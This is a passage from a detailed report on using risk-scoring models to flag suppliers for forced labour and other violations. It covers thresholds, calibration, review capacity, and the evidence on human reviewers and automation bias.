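A supplier can also become a false positive without changing its behaviour, because the world or the software has changed. The 2023 forced-labour model was trained on vessel tracks from 2012 to 2020. Since then, crews may have changed their routes, and more vessels may carry AIS transmitters. McDonald and colleagues found that the share of high-risk vessels in each fleet was generally falling, but they could not tell whether oversight had improved or more ordinary vessels had started using AIS.

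Changes in the software are easier to overlook. Many of the models' features are estimates. Global Fishing Watch's algorithms infer a vessel's type, size and fishing hours from its movements, filling gaps in the official registers. If an update reclassifies a boat from trawler to longliner, the boat moves from a fleet in which the forced-labour model flagged 6% of vessel-years to one in which it flagged 79%.

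Such differences occur in practice. Global Fishing Watch's 2026 risk indicators used a new vessel-type classifier that the organisation had not yet added to its public map, so the same vessel could have different risk results in the indicators and on the map. The organisation planned to align the two in October 2026, and its *Version 5 Data Pipeline Release* (2026) came out on the 21st of that month. A model trained on an earlier pipeline needs to be checked again with the new one, even if the model has not changed.

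A software change typically makes flags jump on the day of an update, across many suppliers at once. Changes in the world usually show up more slowly, as reviewers clear a growing share of flags for the same new reason, such as a rerouted shipping lane. Before an update goes live, the team can score the same month of old records with both versions and examine every supplier whose flag appears or disappears. If the team stores the model and data versions with each flag, a reviewer can check months later whether the supplier changed or only the software did.

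## Setting the threshold and the size of the review queue

Even a model with good labels and correctly matched records will flag some innocent suppliers, so an organisation has to decide how many false positives it will accept. That number depends on what the organisation does with a flag, since an unnecessary phone call does little harm but a wrongly cancelled contract can close a factory. It also depends on staffing, because a team that can review 300 cases a year gains nothing from a threshold that produces 3,000.

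### The cost rule

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the standard method for turning costs into a threshold. Let p be the probability that a supplier is in violation, C_FP the cost of acting against an innocent supplier, and C_FN the cost of leaving a real violation alone. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Doing nothing is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

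(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a false positive and a false negative are equally harmful, the best threshold is 50%. Many programs use that figure by default. *Decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a documentation page for the popular machine-learning library scikit-learn, warns that the library's default of 0.5 is "most likely not optimal".

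The rule gives a different threshold for each action. In this invented example, a desk check costs 500 euros and yields 25,000 euros if it finds a violation. An unannounced audit costs 4,000 euros but uncovers more, so it yields 40,000. Ending an innocent supplier's contract costs 400,000 euros, and keeping a supplier in violation costs 100,000.

| Action | C_FP (euros) | C_FN (euros) | Threshold | Wrong actions accepted for each right one |
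|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk check | 500 | 24,500 | 2% | 49 |
| Unannounced audit | 4,000 | 36,000 | 10% | 9 |
| Ending the contract | 400,000 | 100,000 | 80% | 0.25 |

C_FN for the desk check is 24,500 euros rather than 25,000 because finding the violation would have cost 500. Elkan warns that people often measure the entries of such a table from different baselines. In the well-known German credit dataset, for example, refusing a bad customer costs the bank nothing and refusing a good one costs one unit, although the bank's cash position is the same after either refusal. The yield must also allow for violations the check misses. If a desk check finds only half of them, its average yield per violation falls to 12,500 euros and its threshold doubles to 4%.

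The last column is often the easiest to discuss with the people affected by the result. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains thresholds this way for a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons who perform extensive surgery at a 10% risk of malignancy accept up to nine unnecessary major operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from several countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%, so the researchers use that range instead of a single figure.

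A buyer can do the same. Suppose its managers put the cost of wrongly ending a contract between 200,000 and 600,000 euros, and the cost of a missed violation between 50,000 and 200,000. The threshold then lies between 50% and 92%. In the earlier example of 10,000 suppliers, 19% of the 964 flagged suppliers were in violation, which is below that range, so the flag alone would not justify ending contracts. With the figures in the table, ending contracts with all 964 would cost 313.6 million euros in wrongful terminations and avoid 18 million in missed violations. Desk checks on the same suppliers would cost 482,000 euros and bring in 4.5 million.

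The threshold depends heavily on whose costs the buyer counts. Most of the 400,000 euros might fall on the supplier and its workers. If the buyer counted only the 50,000 euros it would bear itself, the threshold would be 33%, and it would end many more contracts with innocent firms. No score can justify ending a contract if that would leave exploited workers worse off than keeping it and pressing for repairs, even when the violation is real.

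Some common ways of choosing a threshold ignore the consequences of errors. The first forced-labour model for fishing vessels used a version of the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Of the 32 performance measures that Van Calster and colleagues reviewed, only F1 failed both of their criteria: that a model scores best by giving the correct probabilities, and that the measure clearly assesses either statistical quality or the consequences of decisions. They also object to fixed targets such as "at least 90% recall", because meeting them may require a very low threshold in one population and a high one in another.

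### Calibration

The cost rule requires a probability, and many risk scores are not probabilities. A model is calibrated if about 10% of the suppliers it scores at 10% are in violation, and likewise for every other score. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) restates the theorem behind the rule, which is that the best threshold for a calibrated model equals the relative cost of acting.

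A model can rank suppliers well and still be poorly calibrated. Ranking is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen violator scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent supplier. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every probability from the tumour model by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, but no patient would reach the threshold for surgery. A vendor can therefore quote a high AUC for a score that is useless in the cost rule.

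Rare violations often lead to badly calibrated scores because developers rebalance the training data. They discard most of the innocent cases (undersampling), duplicate the violations (oversampling), or create artificial violations that lie between real ones, a method called SMOTE. The model then learns from a world in which half of all suppliers are in violation. If the rebalancing changed only the base rate, the correction is simple. Elkan's theorem on changed base rates, written in terms of odds, is

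true odds = model's odds × [b / (1 − b)] / [t / (1 − t)],

where b is the real base rate and t is the rate in the training data. For a model trained on equal numbers and used where 2% of suppliers are in violation, a score of 0.5 means 2%, and a score of 0.9 means only 16%. The supplier would need a score of about 0.995 to reach the 80% threshold for ending a contract.

Rebalancing seems to bring little benefit. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained a range of medical models on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients, with and without rebalancing. Rebalancing changed the AUC by 0.01 or less on average and never systematically improved it, and it made the predicted probabilities less accurate. This loss of accuracy comes from the altered base rate, so it would affect a supplier model too. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of the field, covers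 71 empirical studies, none of which reported a measure of calibration.

Developers can often repair the scores afterwards by fitting a curve from score to observed violation rate on cases kept out of training. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested two such methods on SMOTE models across five datasets. One fits an S-shaped curve, and the other fits any curve that never goes down. They cut the average gap between predicted and observed rates from 6.1 percentage points to 2.1 and 2.5. Undersampling did far more damage. On a dataset with 70 ordinary cases for each rare one, it widened the gap from 0.8 points to 39.5. Liu attributes this mainly to the training set of about 50 cases, but the control experiment also used a balanced sample of about 50, so it could not separate the effect of size from that of the changed base rate. Liu did not test the two repairs on undersampled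 models, and *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* cites simulations in which recalibration did not always work. Training on the original data and moving the threshold is safer, and Elkan also recommends it.

To check calibration, a buyer can group suppliers by score, inspect a random sample from each group, and compare the group's average score with the share found in violation. Groups with low scores need many inspections. If 4 of 200 inspected suppliers are in violation, the observed rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%. This interval is too wide to tell whether a desk check with a 2% threshold pays for itself. A threshold of 10% or more is much easier to verify.

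### The clothing orders

Caro and colleagues' study of unauthorised subcontracting shows what can happen when scores shift but the threshold does not. The study covered orders from 30 buyers between October 2013 and May 2014. The 226 factories passed on 36.4% of these orders without authorisation; 128 factories never did so, 72 did so with some orders, and 26 did so with every order.

The strongest predictor was whether the factory had subcontracted its previous order. If it had, the next order was about 31 percentage points more likely to be subcontracted, probably because a factory that is overloaded one week is often still overloaded the next. A price 25% below the factory's usual level added about 3 points, while an order for a major brand was about 8 points less likely to be subcontracted. Orders with longer lead times were subcontracted more often than rushed ones. The researchers suggest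 that this is because basic garments, which buyers order far in advance, are simple enough for informal workshops to make.

They then built four prediction models, all linear regressions with a threshold of 0.5:

- The order model used the price, lead time, size and product category of the order, whether the buyer was a major brand, and how often the factory made that kind of product.
- The factory model added each factory's own baseline rate of subcontracting.
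- The previous-order model used the order details and whether the factory had subcontracted its last order.
- The factory-type model assumed that factories which had always or never subcontracted would continue to do so, and used order details for the rest.

To imitate real use, the researchers sorted the orders by delivery date, trained each model on the earlier ones and tested it on the later ones. The table gives the false positive rate, followed by recall, for four ways of dividing the data.

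| Model | Trained on first 20% | First 40% | First 60% | First 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 5% / 21% | 16% / 32% | 18% / 26% | 18% / 23% |
| Factory | 8% / 70% | 11% / 79% | 16% / 87% | 28% / 92% |
| Previous order | 5% / 92% | 6% / 91% | 7% / 91% | 8% / 92% |
| Factory type | 10% / 64% | 15% / 69% | 20% / 81% | 28% / 64% |

More training data unexpectedly raised the factory model's false positive rate. Caro and colleagues give two reasons. Subcontracting follows seasonal peaks in workload, and eight months of data are too few to model a season. The larger training sets also led to overfitting, meaning that the model learned accidental details of past orders that did not carry over to later ones.

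Their other figures suggest that keeping the threshold fixed caused much of the rise in false positives. The factory model's AUC barely fell, from 0.91 to 0.89, so it still ranked orders almost as well as before. But the share of test orders that it flagged, calculated from the error rates, rose from 31% to 61%, while the share that factories had really subcontracted rose only from 38% to 52%, so the model went from flagging too few orders to flagging too many. A higher threshold in the last test would have removed some of the false positives but also reduced recall somewhat. A buyer using such a model could notice the change from the monthly number of flags, before reviewing any of them.

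The previous-order model stayed steady, probably because each new order updated it. But it requires the buyer to know what happened to the last order, which the researchers doubt is realistic for every factory. For new suppliers with no record, they tried a model based on size, country, product range and customers. Across ten random splits of the data, it wrongly flagged 13% to 38% of the factories that never subcontracted and missed 17% to 54% of those that did.

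All of these errors concern subcontracting, which is only a proxy for bad conditions. The middleman approved factories that had passed a building inspection, so an unapproved workshop may simply lack the inspection certificate. Caro and colleagues say a model would ideally predict the violations themselves. Even a summary from the lead author's own business school, UCLA Anderson Review's *How Brands Can Anticipate Unauthorized Subcontracting of Apparel Manufacturing*, leaves out this distinction and reports the researchers as concluding that brands could infer when their goods are going to "substandard shops".

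Precision again depends on the base rate. The factory model trained on the first 40% of orders had a precision of about 83%, but this would fall to only 13% for a violation that affects 2% of orders. Given the costs in the table above, 13% would still be high enough to justify an audit, but not to cancel a contract.

### When reviewers cannot take every case

The cost rule assumes that an organisation can act on every case above the threshold, but often it can't. According to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is responsible for about 8 million workplaces and can visit fewer than 1% of them. Flores and colleagues distinguish situations like this, where a fixed number of places makes each choice affect the others, from those where each case can be decided on its own merits. When the number of places is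 fixed, the useful measures are precision and recall among the cases that fit in the queue. Calibration matters less because the team works down a ranked list.

A supplier with a lower probability of a violation should sometimes rank higher on the list because more people could be harmed. A 30% chance of forced labour in a workshop of 20 people puts 6 workers at risk on average, while a 10% chance in a factory of 500 puts 50 at risk. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) studied an OSHA programme that chose some of its inspections at random, so they could measure the effect of an inspection. On average, each one led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a drop of 9%. They estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would prevent the most. Choosing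 those with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well. This helps organisations that can predict harm but have no random inspections from which to estimate the effect of a visit.

The threshold is also harder to set when cases arrive one by one. *Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources* (2021) considers an inspector who must decide on each transaction as it arrives and cannot go back to it. If the threshold is too low, the inspections may run out before riskier transactions arrive, and if it is too high, some inspections go unused. The threshold can instead change over time with the flow of cases. Customs officers face this kind of immediate decision when a container is about to leave the port. But a factory will usually still be there next month, so a buyer can collect flags for a few weeks and review the highest-ranked ones together.

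A queue limit can also hide how much an organisation is missing. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) describes a severe case in its *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018). U.S. Bank capped the number of alerts from its software for detecting suspicious transactions because it had only about 30 investigators. Its staff tested the caps by reviewing samples of the alerts just below the cut-off. In November 2011 they concluded that, over the past year, an average of 50% of the sampled transactions had led to a report to the authorities. The bank kept the caps and stopped the testing in April 2012. It later had to file more than 2,000 late reports on transactions worth over $700 million, some of them linked to other failings, and FinCEN announced a penalty of $185 million.

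A report of suspicion isn't proof of a crime, so the 50% is not a precision in the sense used for suppliers. But any supplier team can easily copy the bank's test by writing down two cut-offs, the one that costs justify and the one that staffing allows, and regularly reviewing a small sample of the flags between them. In the running example, checking an average flag brings in about 4,200 euros after the cost of the check. If flags at the bottom of the queue were only half as likely to be correct, each desk check would still bring in about 1,800 euros, which a manager can compare with a reviewer's salary.

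Another reason to include some suppliers with lower scores in the queue is to learn the true pattern of fraud. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) shows that an insurer may never learn this pattern if it always investigates the claims it thinks are most likely to be fraudulent. The paper proposes selecting claims at random, but giving more suspicious claims a higher chance of selection.

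### Combining two signals

A buyer who finds a precision of 19% too low can ask for a second piece of evidence. Suppose that a second signal, such as a workers' hotline, triggers for 70% of suppliers in violation and 10% of the others, and that both rates are the same whether or not the model flagged the supplier. The figures for the 10,000 suppliers, 200 of them in violation, are then as follows.

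| Rule for flagging | Correct flags | False positives | Precision | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 180 | 784 | 19% | 20 |
| Both signals | 126 | 78 | 62% | 74 |
| Either signal | 194 | 1,686 | 10% | 6 |

Requiring both signals removes nine-tenths of the false positives, but it also loses 54 of the 180 violations that the model found. The buyer need not accept that loss when the action is cheap. Of the 760 suppliers that only the model flagged, 54, or 7%, are in violation, well above the 2% threshold for a desk check. The sensible arrangement is to review the 204 suppliers with both signals first, then as many of the 760 as staffing allows, and to require both signals only for more expensive steps.

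The model's flag and the hotline signal together don't justify ending a contract. To raise the probability of a violation from 2% to 80%, the evidence must be 196 times as common among violators as among innocent suppliers. The flag is about 11 times as common among violators (90% against 8%), and the hotline signal is 7 times as common. The ratios for independent signals multiply, so together the two reach about 79.

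Two signals can be multiplied only if they are independent. Suppose the second signal is a news alert based on the same article that raised the model's score, and it is triggered for 80% of flagged suppliers, whether they are guilty or not. Requiring both signals would cut the flags from 964 to 771 and the correct ones from 180 to 144. The buyer would lose 36 real cases with no gain in precision, which would stay at 19%. A system that multiplied the signals as if they were independent would still report a 62% probability that a supplier flagged by both was guilty.

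Elkan describes the same fault in naive Bayes classifiers, which treat every feature as independent evidence. Their probabilities are usually too close to 0 or 1, although they tend to rank cases in the right order. A team can therefore use such a score to order a queue, but should recalibrate it before putting it into the cost rule. The two models in the US West Coast fishing system have a milder form of the problem, because both were trained on the same landing records and an error in those records could make both wrong.

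The buyer can use reviewers' findings to check whether the two signals are independent. If the hotline signal is triggered for 10% of all innocent suppliers, it should also be triggered for about 10% of the flagged suppliers that reviewers clear. A much higher share means that the two signals share a source or are wrong for the same reason, and the buyer should count them as little more than one signal.

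### Suppliers with few inspections

Ranking by past results is unreliable when most suppliers have a short record. A supplier that failed its only inspection has a failure rate of 100%, and one that failed 20 of 100 inspections has a rate of 20%, but the second is the more reliable choice for an inspector who wants to find violations.

Lane, Arthur and colleagues (2017), in *When does poor governance presage biosecurity risk?*, dealt with this problem in Australian fruit imports. Their records covered about 48,300 inspections from 2007 to 2011 and 3,655 suppliers in 127 countries, many of whom had seen very few inspections. They used empirical Bayes smoothing, which pulls each supplier's rate towards the average for its product and year. If a supplier failed x of n inspections, its smoothed rate is

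(x + α) / (n + α + β),

where α and β come from the results of all suppliers of that product in that year. They work like a stock of earlier inspections that every supplier starts with, α of them failed and β passed. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 19, everyone starts at 5%. The last column below gives the probability that the supplier's true failure rate is above 10%.

| Record | Raw rate | Smoothed rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 10% |
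|---|---|---|---|
| Never inspected | none | 5% | 14% |
| Failed 1 of 1 | 100% | 9.5% | 39% |
| Passed 1 of 1 | 0% | 4.8% | 12% |
| Failed 20 of 100 | 20% | 17.5% | 99% |
| Passed 100 of 100 | 0% | 0.8% | almost 0% |

One failure nearly doubles a new supplier's estimated failure rate, but it takes many failures to move that rate far from the average. The supplier with the long record now ranks above the one with a single failure.

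In the Australian data, Lane and colleagues used each year's rates to predict which consignments would carry regulated pests the next year. Raw rates for each supplier and product gave AUCs between 0.88 and 0.92, and smoothed rates gave modestly higher AUCs, between 0.90 and 0.94. But when they used past paperwork failures as the predictor instead of past pests, one of their two unsmoothed versions did better than the smoothed one in all four years.

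Those high AUCs come partly from differences between products. Inspectors found contamination in 55.8% of kiwi fruit consignments and 1.3% of cashew consignments, so a model can get a high AUC just by ranking kiwi suppliers above the others. Results within single products varied widely, which is another reason to compare suppliers within groups.

Lane and colleagues then suggest ranking suppliers by the probability that their risk is high, and inspecting everyone above a cut-off or, if money is short, those at the top of the list. Of the last two columns in the table, the smoothed rate is the right one for choosing whom to inspect, because it predicts how often an inspection will find something. The chance of exceeding 10% is better for a step that assumes a persistent problem, such as a formal warning. The supplier that failed its only inspection has a 39% chance of exceeding 10%, which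 is a good reason to inspect it again but not to warn it.

A strict threshold can make flags reliable even when each record is short, but it finds few violators. *Reasonable Doubt* (Kline and Walters, 2020) studies experiments that detect racial discrimination by sending job applications to employers and comparing the replies. With ten applications per job, a strict rule would flag only 7% to 10% of the jobs where the employer discriminates and fewer than 0.2% of the others. Kline and Walters estimate that 17% of employers discriminate, so at least 87% of the flags would be correct. To find most offenders, an inspectorate would need a longer record for each employer, or a lower threshold and more reviewers.

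## Why the final judgement is left to people, and how well they make it

An organisation can use the cost rule to decide which flags are worth a desk check or an audit, but not who should do the checking or decide what the evidence means. Many organisations leave that to a person, for five reasons. A reviewer can find information that the model doesn't have. A score doesn't prove a violation. What counts as a violation depends on people's values. Somebody has to answer for the decision. And a model can repeat one mistake across thousands of suppliers. Some of these reasons hold only if people judge well, and experiments show that they often don't.

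### Facts the model does not have

A reviewer can phone or visit a supplier, or ask for its payroll. One fact learned this way, such as a fishing crew's shift pattern, may settle the case.

Some of the best evidence that people use such facts in real work comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call screeners there decide whether a report of neglect or abuse needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county began giving them risk scores from 1 to 20, which software calculated from government records. If the score for the risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18, the software marked the case "mandatory", and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to close it. The county later discovered that a fault had put wrong values, often zeros, into some of the inputs, so some of the scores screeners saw were wrong.

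De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. They studied 11,802 cases decided from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those in which the screener had no choice.

| What the screener saw | Share sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
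| Score of 11 to 15, correct or too high | about 30% |
| "Mandatory", all cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory" by mistake | 57% |

The screeners were good at noticing scores that were too low. Some cases had a shown score of 11 to 15 that should have been higher. When the screeners investigated these cases, social workers offered services in more than half of them, compared with 15% of the other cases with the same shown score. The screeners had evidently learned something from the call or the original records.

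The reviewers were worse at noticing scores that were too high, the error that harms an innocent supplier. They still sent 57% of the wrongly marked cases for investigation. This figure may overstate their gullibility, because most wrong scores were close to the correct ones, and a case that should have scored 17 may well deserve a visit. But below the top of the scale, they treated cases with inflated scores much like cases with correct ones.

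The screeners also had an advantage over most supplier teams because they handled every call, whatever its score, and could catch cases that the software had scored too low. A reviewer who sees only flagged suppliers can clear false positives but can't find false negatives.

People who know their field can choose whom to examine better than a risk score does. In Senegal, tax inspectors chose half of the firms for the annual audit programme and a risk-scoring formula chose the other half. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the formula's audits detected 47% less evasion. Staff were also 17 percentage points less likely to carry out those audits, so they may have put less effort into cases they had not chosen. But the researchers estimate that even a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately. *Reproducibility package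 for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026) lists tax returns, customs records and trading partners' reports among the study's data, which suggests that the inspectors knew things that such records leave out.

Another experiment with Senegal's tax administration had the opposite result. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, studied how officials valued more than 41,600 properties in 94 neighbourhoods of Dakar. In half the neighbourhoods, officials estimated each property's rental value on the spot. In the other half, an algorithm calculated it from satellite images and details the officials had recorded. The researchers compared the results with certified assessors' valuations of 2,289 properties. The algorithm's valuations were 45% closer to the assessors' than the officials' were. A version that used nothing from the officials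 was 56% closer, because officials had entered some of the details wrongly. Although the officials had visited the properties, they had little useful knowledge to add.

Knebelmann and colleagues explain why the two experiments differ. The Dakar algorithm learned from 4,916 professional valuations, whereas the researchers in the audit study could not observe evasion beforehand and had to use something closer to a standard risk formula. The audit inspectors were also highly skilled. Supplier models have few reliable labels, which makes them more like the audit formula, so a knowledgeable reviewer should have plenty to add. But a junior analyst with no experience of factories may be more like the Dakar officials.

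### A score is not proof

Most of the flagged suppliers in the running example had done nothing wrong. This is a strong reason to gather more evidence before acting, but a weaker reason to have a person gather it, because the supplier needs the evidence to be new and reliable no matter who collects it.

*Redrawing the AI Map* distinguishes scoring a supplier from approving one, and uses financial audits to explain what approval requires beyond a score. Software can retrieve invoices, compare contracts and flag anomalies, but the auditor's conclusion has no standing without a trail of evidence, a review and a signature. The paper illustrates this theory without testing it. Its argument about approval is persuasive, but it is too optimistic in treating scores as easy to verify. Anyone can check that the software has combined its inputs correctly, while finding out whether the supplier is in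 violation takes an investigation.

### Deciding what counts as a violation

Suppose workers at a factory each paid a recruiter a month's wages to get their jobs. Someone has to decide whether that is a violation, whether it is worse than unpaid overtime, and which of the two the buyer should deal with first. Data can inform these decisions, but the answers also depend on values.

Companies carry out human rights due diligence to identify, prevent and account for harm in their supply chains. This duty began with United Nations principles in 2011 and has since entered national laws. Sarfaty, who studied supply-chain technology firms, argues in the CLS Blue Sky Blog that a vendor whose software ranks the risks is helping to interpret that legal duty. She thinks this leaves human rights questions to private firms and their proprietary models, and gives less weight to consulting the people affected.

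Eller and Duval (2026), in *The "Digital Turn" of Value Chain Due Diligence Regulation*, describe Prewave, an Austrian company whose software scans news, social media and public databases for signs of trouble at suppliers. The software infers workers' concerns from what they and others have posted, without asking them. Eller and Duval argue that this gives more weight to harms that leave a digital trace and hides slower causes, such as a buyer's own pressure on prices. Their evidence comes from company materials, industry events and 12 conversations with experts, so it can show how a tool defines risk but not how many of its flags are wrong.

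A reviewer can decide that the conduct behind a flag isn't serious, but will never see suppliers whose conduct falls outside the vendor's definition of suspicious.

Reviewers also disagree about values. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the European Union's AI law, points out that human overseers must protect fundamental rights as well as check accuracy. When software ranks job applicants, for example, the overseer has to apply discrimination law, whatever statistical measure of fairness the software's provider prefers. Often there is no agreed correct answer to compare the overseer's decision with.

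Reviewers' personal values can also make decisions unfair. The Dakar officials valued the same photographed property 31% lower when the researchers described its owner as retired, although retired people's properties were not worth less. The officials may have meant to be kind, but this made an owner's tax depend on an official's sympathies.

The argument from values is therefore strongest before the model scores any supplier. People should write the definition of a violation, consult workers and suppliers about it, and decide the cases it doesn't cover. The argument does not justify letting each reviewer apply a personal standard.

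### Someone to answer for the decision

A supplier that loses a contract needs someone who can explain the decision and, if it was wrong, reverse it. That person has to come from the buyer's organisation, even if a vendor supplied the score. The law may also require a person to make the decision, as a later section explains.

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requiring human oversight shifts blame from the leaders who chose a system to the staff who operate it. In Green's example, Detroit police arrested a man after facial recognition software misidentified him. The police chief blamed "a horrible investigation", despite having admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time.

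A reviewer can fairly be held responsible for how they read the evidence. Managers choose the vendor, the threshold and the number of cases each reviewer must close in a day, and they should be named as responsible for those choices.

People may care less than expected about whether a human made the decision. Knebelmann and colleagues showed taxpayers in Dakar hypothetical tax bills and varied whether an official or an algorithm had valued the property. This made no significant difference to their willingness to pay. When the researchers explained that the algorithm was more equitable, taxpayers slightly preferred it. An accusation of forced labour is far more serious than a tax bill, so suppliers may feel differently. They will still need someone to appeal to.

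### One mistake, thousands of suppliers

The fault in the Allegheny software put the same kinds of wrong value into many cases. A careless reviewer harms only the suppliers in their own queue, and if different reviewers make different mistakes, the harm need not all fall on the same group of suppliers.

People's mistakes are only partly independent, however, so employing many reviewers doesn't make their errors cancel out. In Dakar, differences between individual officials explained 34% of the variation in how far property valuations were off. But the officials also shared a tendency to undervalue property, especially expensive property. Owners of the most valuable fifth of properties faced an effective tax rate of 1.7%, when the tax code implied 8.6%.

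A repeated error can also be easier to correct. The county could repair its database queries once, whereas a manager with 50 inconsistent reviewers would have to change the habits of each. But someone has to notice the pattern first, and a reviewer who handles cases one at a time may not realise that the same wrong field affected 40 of them. The Allegheny screeners worked around many wrong scores without finding the cause. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the screeners might have found it if the software had displayed its inputs. A supplier team can improve its chances of finding such errors by showing reviewers the inputs and comparing their reasons for clearing flags.

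### Deference, bad overrides and false reassurance

The main objection to human review is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead a reviewer to confirm a false flag despite evidence against it, or to ignore a problem because the software raised no alarm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. Green cites a study of police in London who believed facial recognition matches were correct three times as often as they were.

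Review can lose much of its benefit if the reviewer even occasionally accepts a flag without checking it. In the running example, suppose a careful reviewer confirms 90% of flagged suppliers that are in violation and wrongly confirms 10% of the innocent ones. The table shows the results if the reviewer accepts some flags unchecked.

| Flags accepted unchecked | Violations confirmed | Innocent suppliers "confirmed" | Precision after review |
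|---|---|---|---|
| None | 162 | 78 | 67% |
| One in five | 166 | 220 | 43% |
| Half | 171 | 431 | 28% |
| All | 180 | 784 | 19% |

Skipping one check in five nearly triples the number of innocent suppliers with a finding against them.

Evidence from courts suggests that experienced decision-makers don't always defer to risk scores. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, concludes that the scores have had at most a very modest effect on judges' decisions, and cites evidence that the effect shrinks over time. The high-quality studies cover only a few tools, mostly in the United States.

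A judge who ignores the score may not be correcting an error. Green cites evidence that American judges often override recommendations to release defendants, and treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene in the least accurate recommendations. Reviewers can therefore reject many flags and still reject the wrong ones, so counting overrides doesn't show a manager whether reviewers were right to disagree with the model.

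Human review can also make a bad system look safe. Green examined 41 policies on government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green argues that people can't reliably provide the protection these policies depend on, and that the policies therefore make it easier to adopt flawed software. Austria's employment service, for instance, praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it just a "second opinion" when critics raised concerns.

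According to a public register of algorithms, caseworkers have the final say over Avola, a decision-support tool. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance", because caseworkers may believe the software simply applies the law, and their managers may encourage that belief.

Green concludes that an organisation should improve or stop using an algorithm that it trusts only when people frequently override it. That is too strict for a model that only lists suppliers to check, because such a list can be useful even when reviewers rightly clear most of its flags. Green's conclusion is much more convincing when an organisation attaches penalties to the flags and cites its reviewers as the safeguard.

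### People and AI tested together

A reviewer who uses a model can make better decisions than a person working alone, but worse ones than the model alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured performance gaps using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

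The result depended on whether people or the model were better to begin with. The accuracy figures below come from an experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Across all the experiments, when people alone were better than the AI, people and AI together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

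In more than 95% of the systems in these experiments, a person made the final decision, as in supplier review. But in most of the decision tasks, the AI and the person each made a complete decision about the same case. The results are therefore most relevant to a reviewer who reads the file the model has scored, and much less relevant to an inspector who visits the factory and gathers new facts.

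Better AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text and other content, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included AI working alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).

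Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. This finding is exploratory, and the 2024 analysis included only three such experiments. But it fits the evidence from Allegheny and Senegal, where people helped most when they had information that the software lacked.

In the 2024 analysis, explaining the AI's output made no significant difference, but in the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI when it gave an explanation. The extra gain could come from people deferring more to an AI that is usually right, so it doesn't show that explanations help them catch its errors. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

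### AI agents as reviewers

Much of a reviewer's work is desk research, such as checking a company register, tracing a news story to its source or reading an audit report. AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, can now do a lot of it. In the 2026 meta-analysis, for example, agents collected 15,495 records, selected 2,403 for full review and extracted results from the 420 papers that qualified.

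Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage and used a second agent, built on a different family of models, to check more. They warn that agents can misread a study, that an early mistake affects every later step, and that different models may make similar errors. A sample of 30 is also so small that the true error rate could be almost 10% even if all 30 are correct.

Agents weaken some of the arguments for a human reviewer much more than others. The last column of the table is based on the stronger assumption that a model judges cases better than the reviewer does.

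| Argument | If agents do the desk research | If a model also judges better |
|---|---|---|
| People can obtain missing facts | Survives for visits, confidential interviews and offline records | Survives for collecting facts, fails for weighing them |
| A score is not proof | An agent can collect much of the further evidence | Fails as a reason to use a person |
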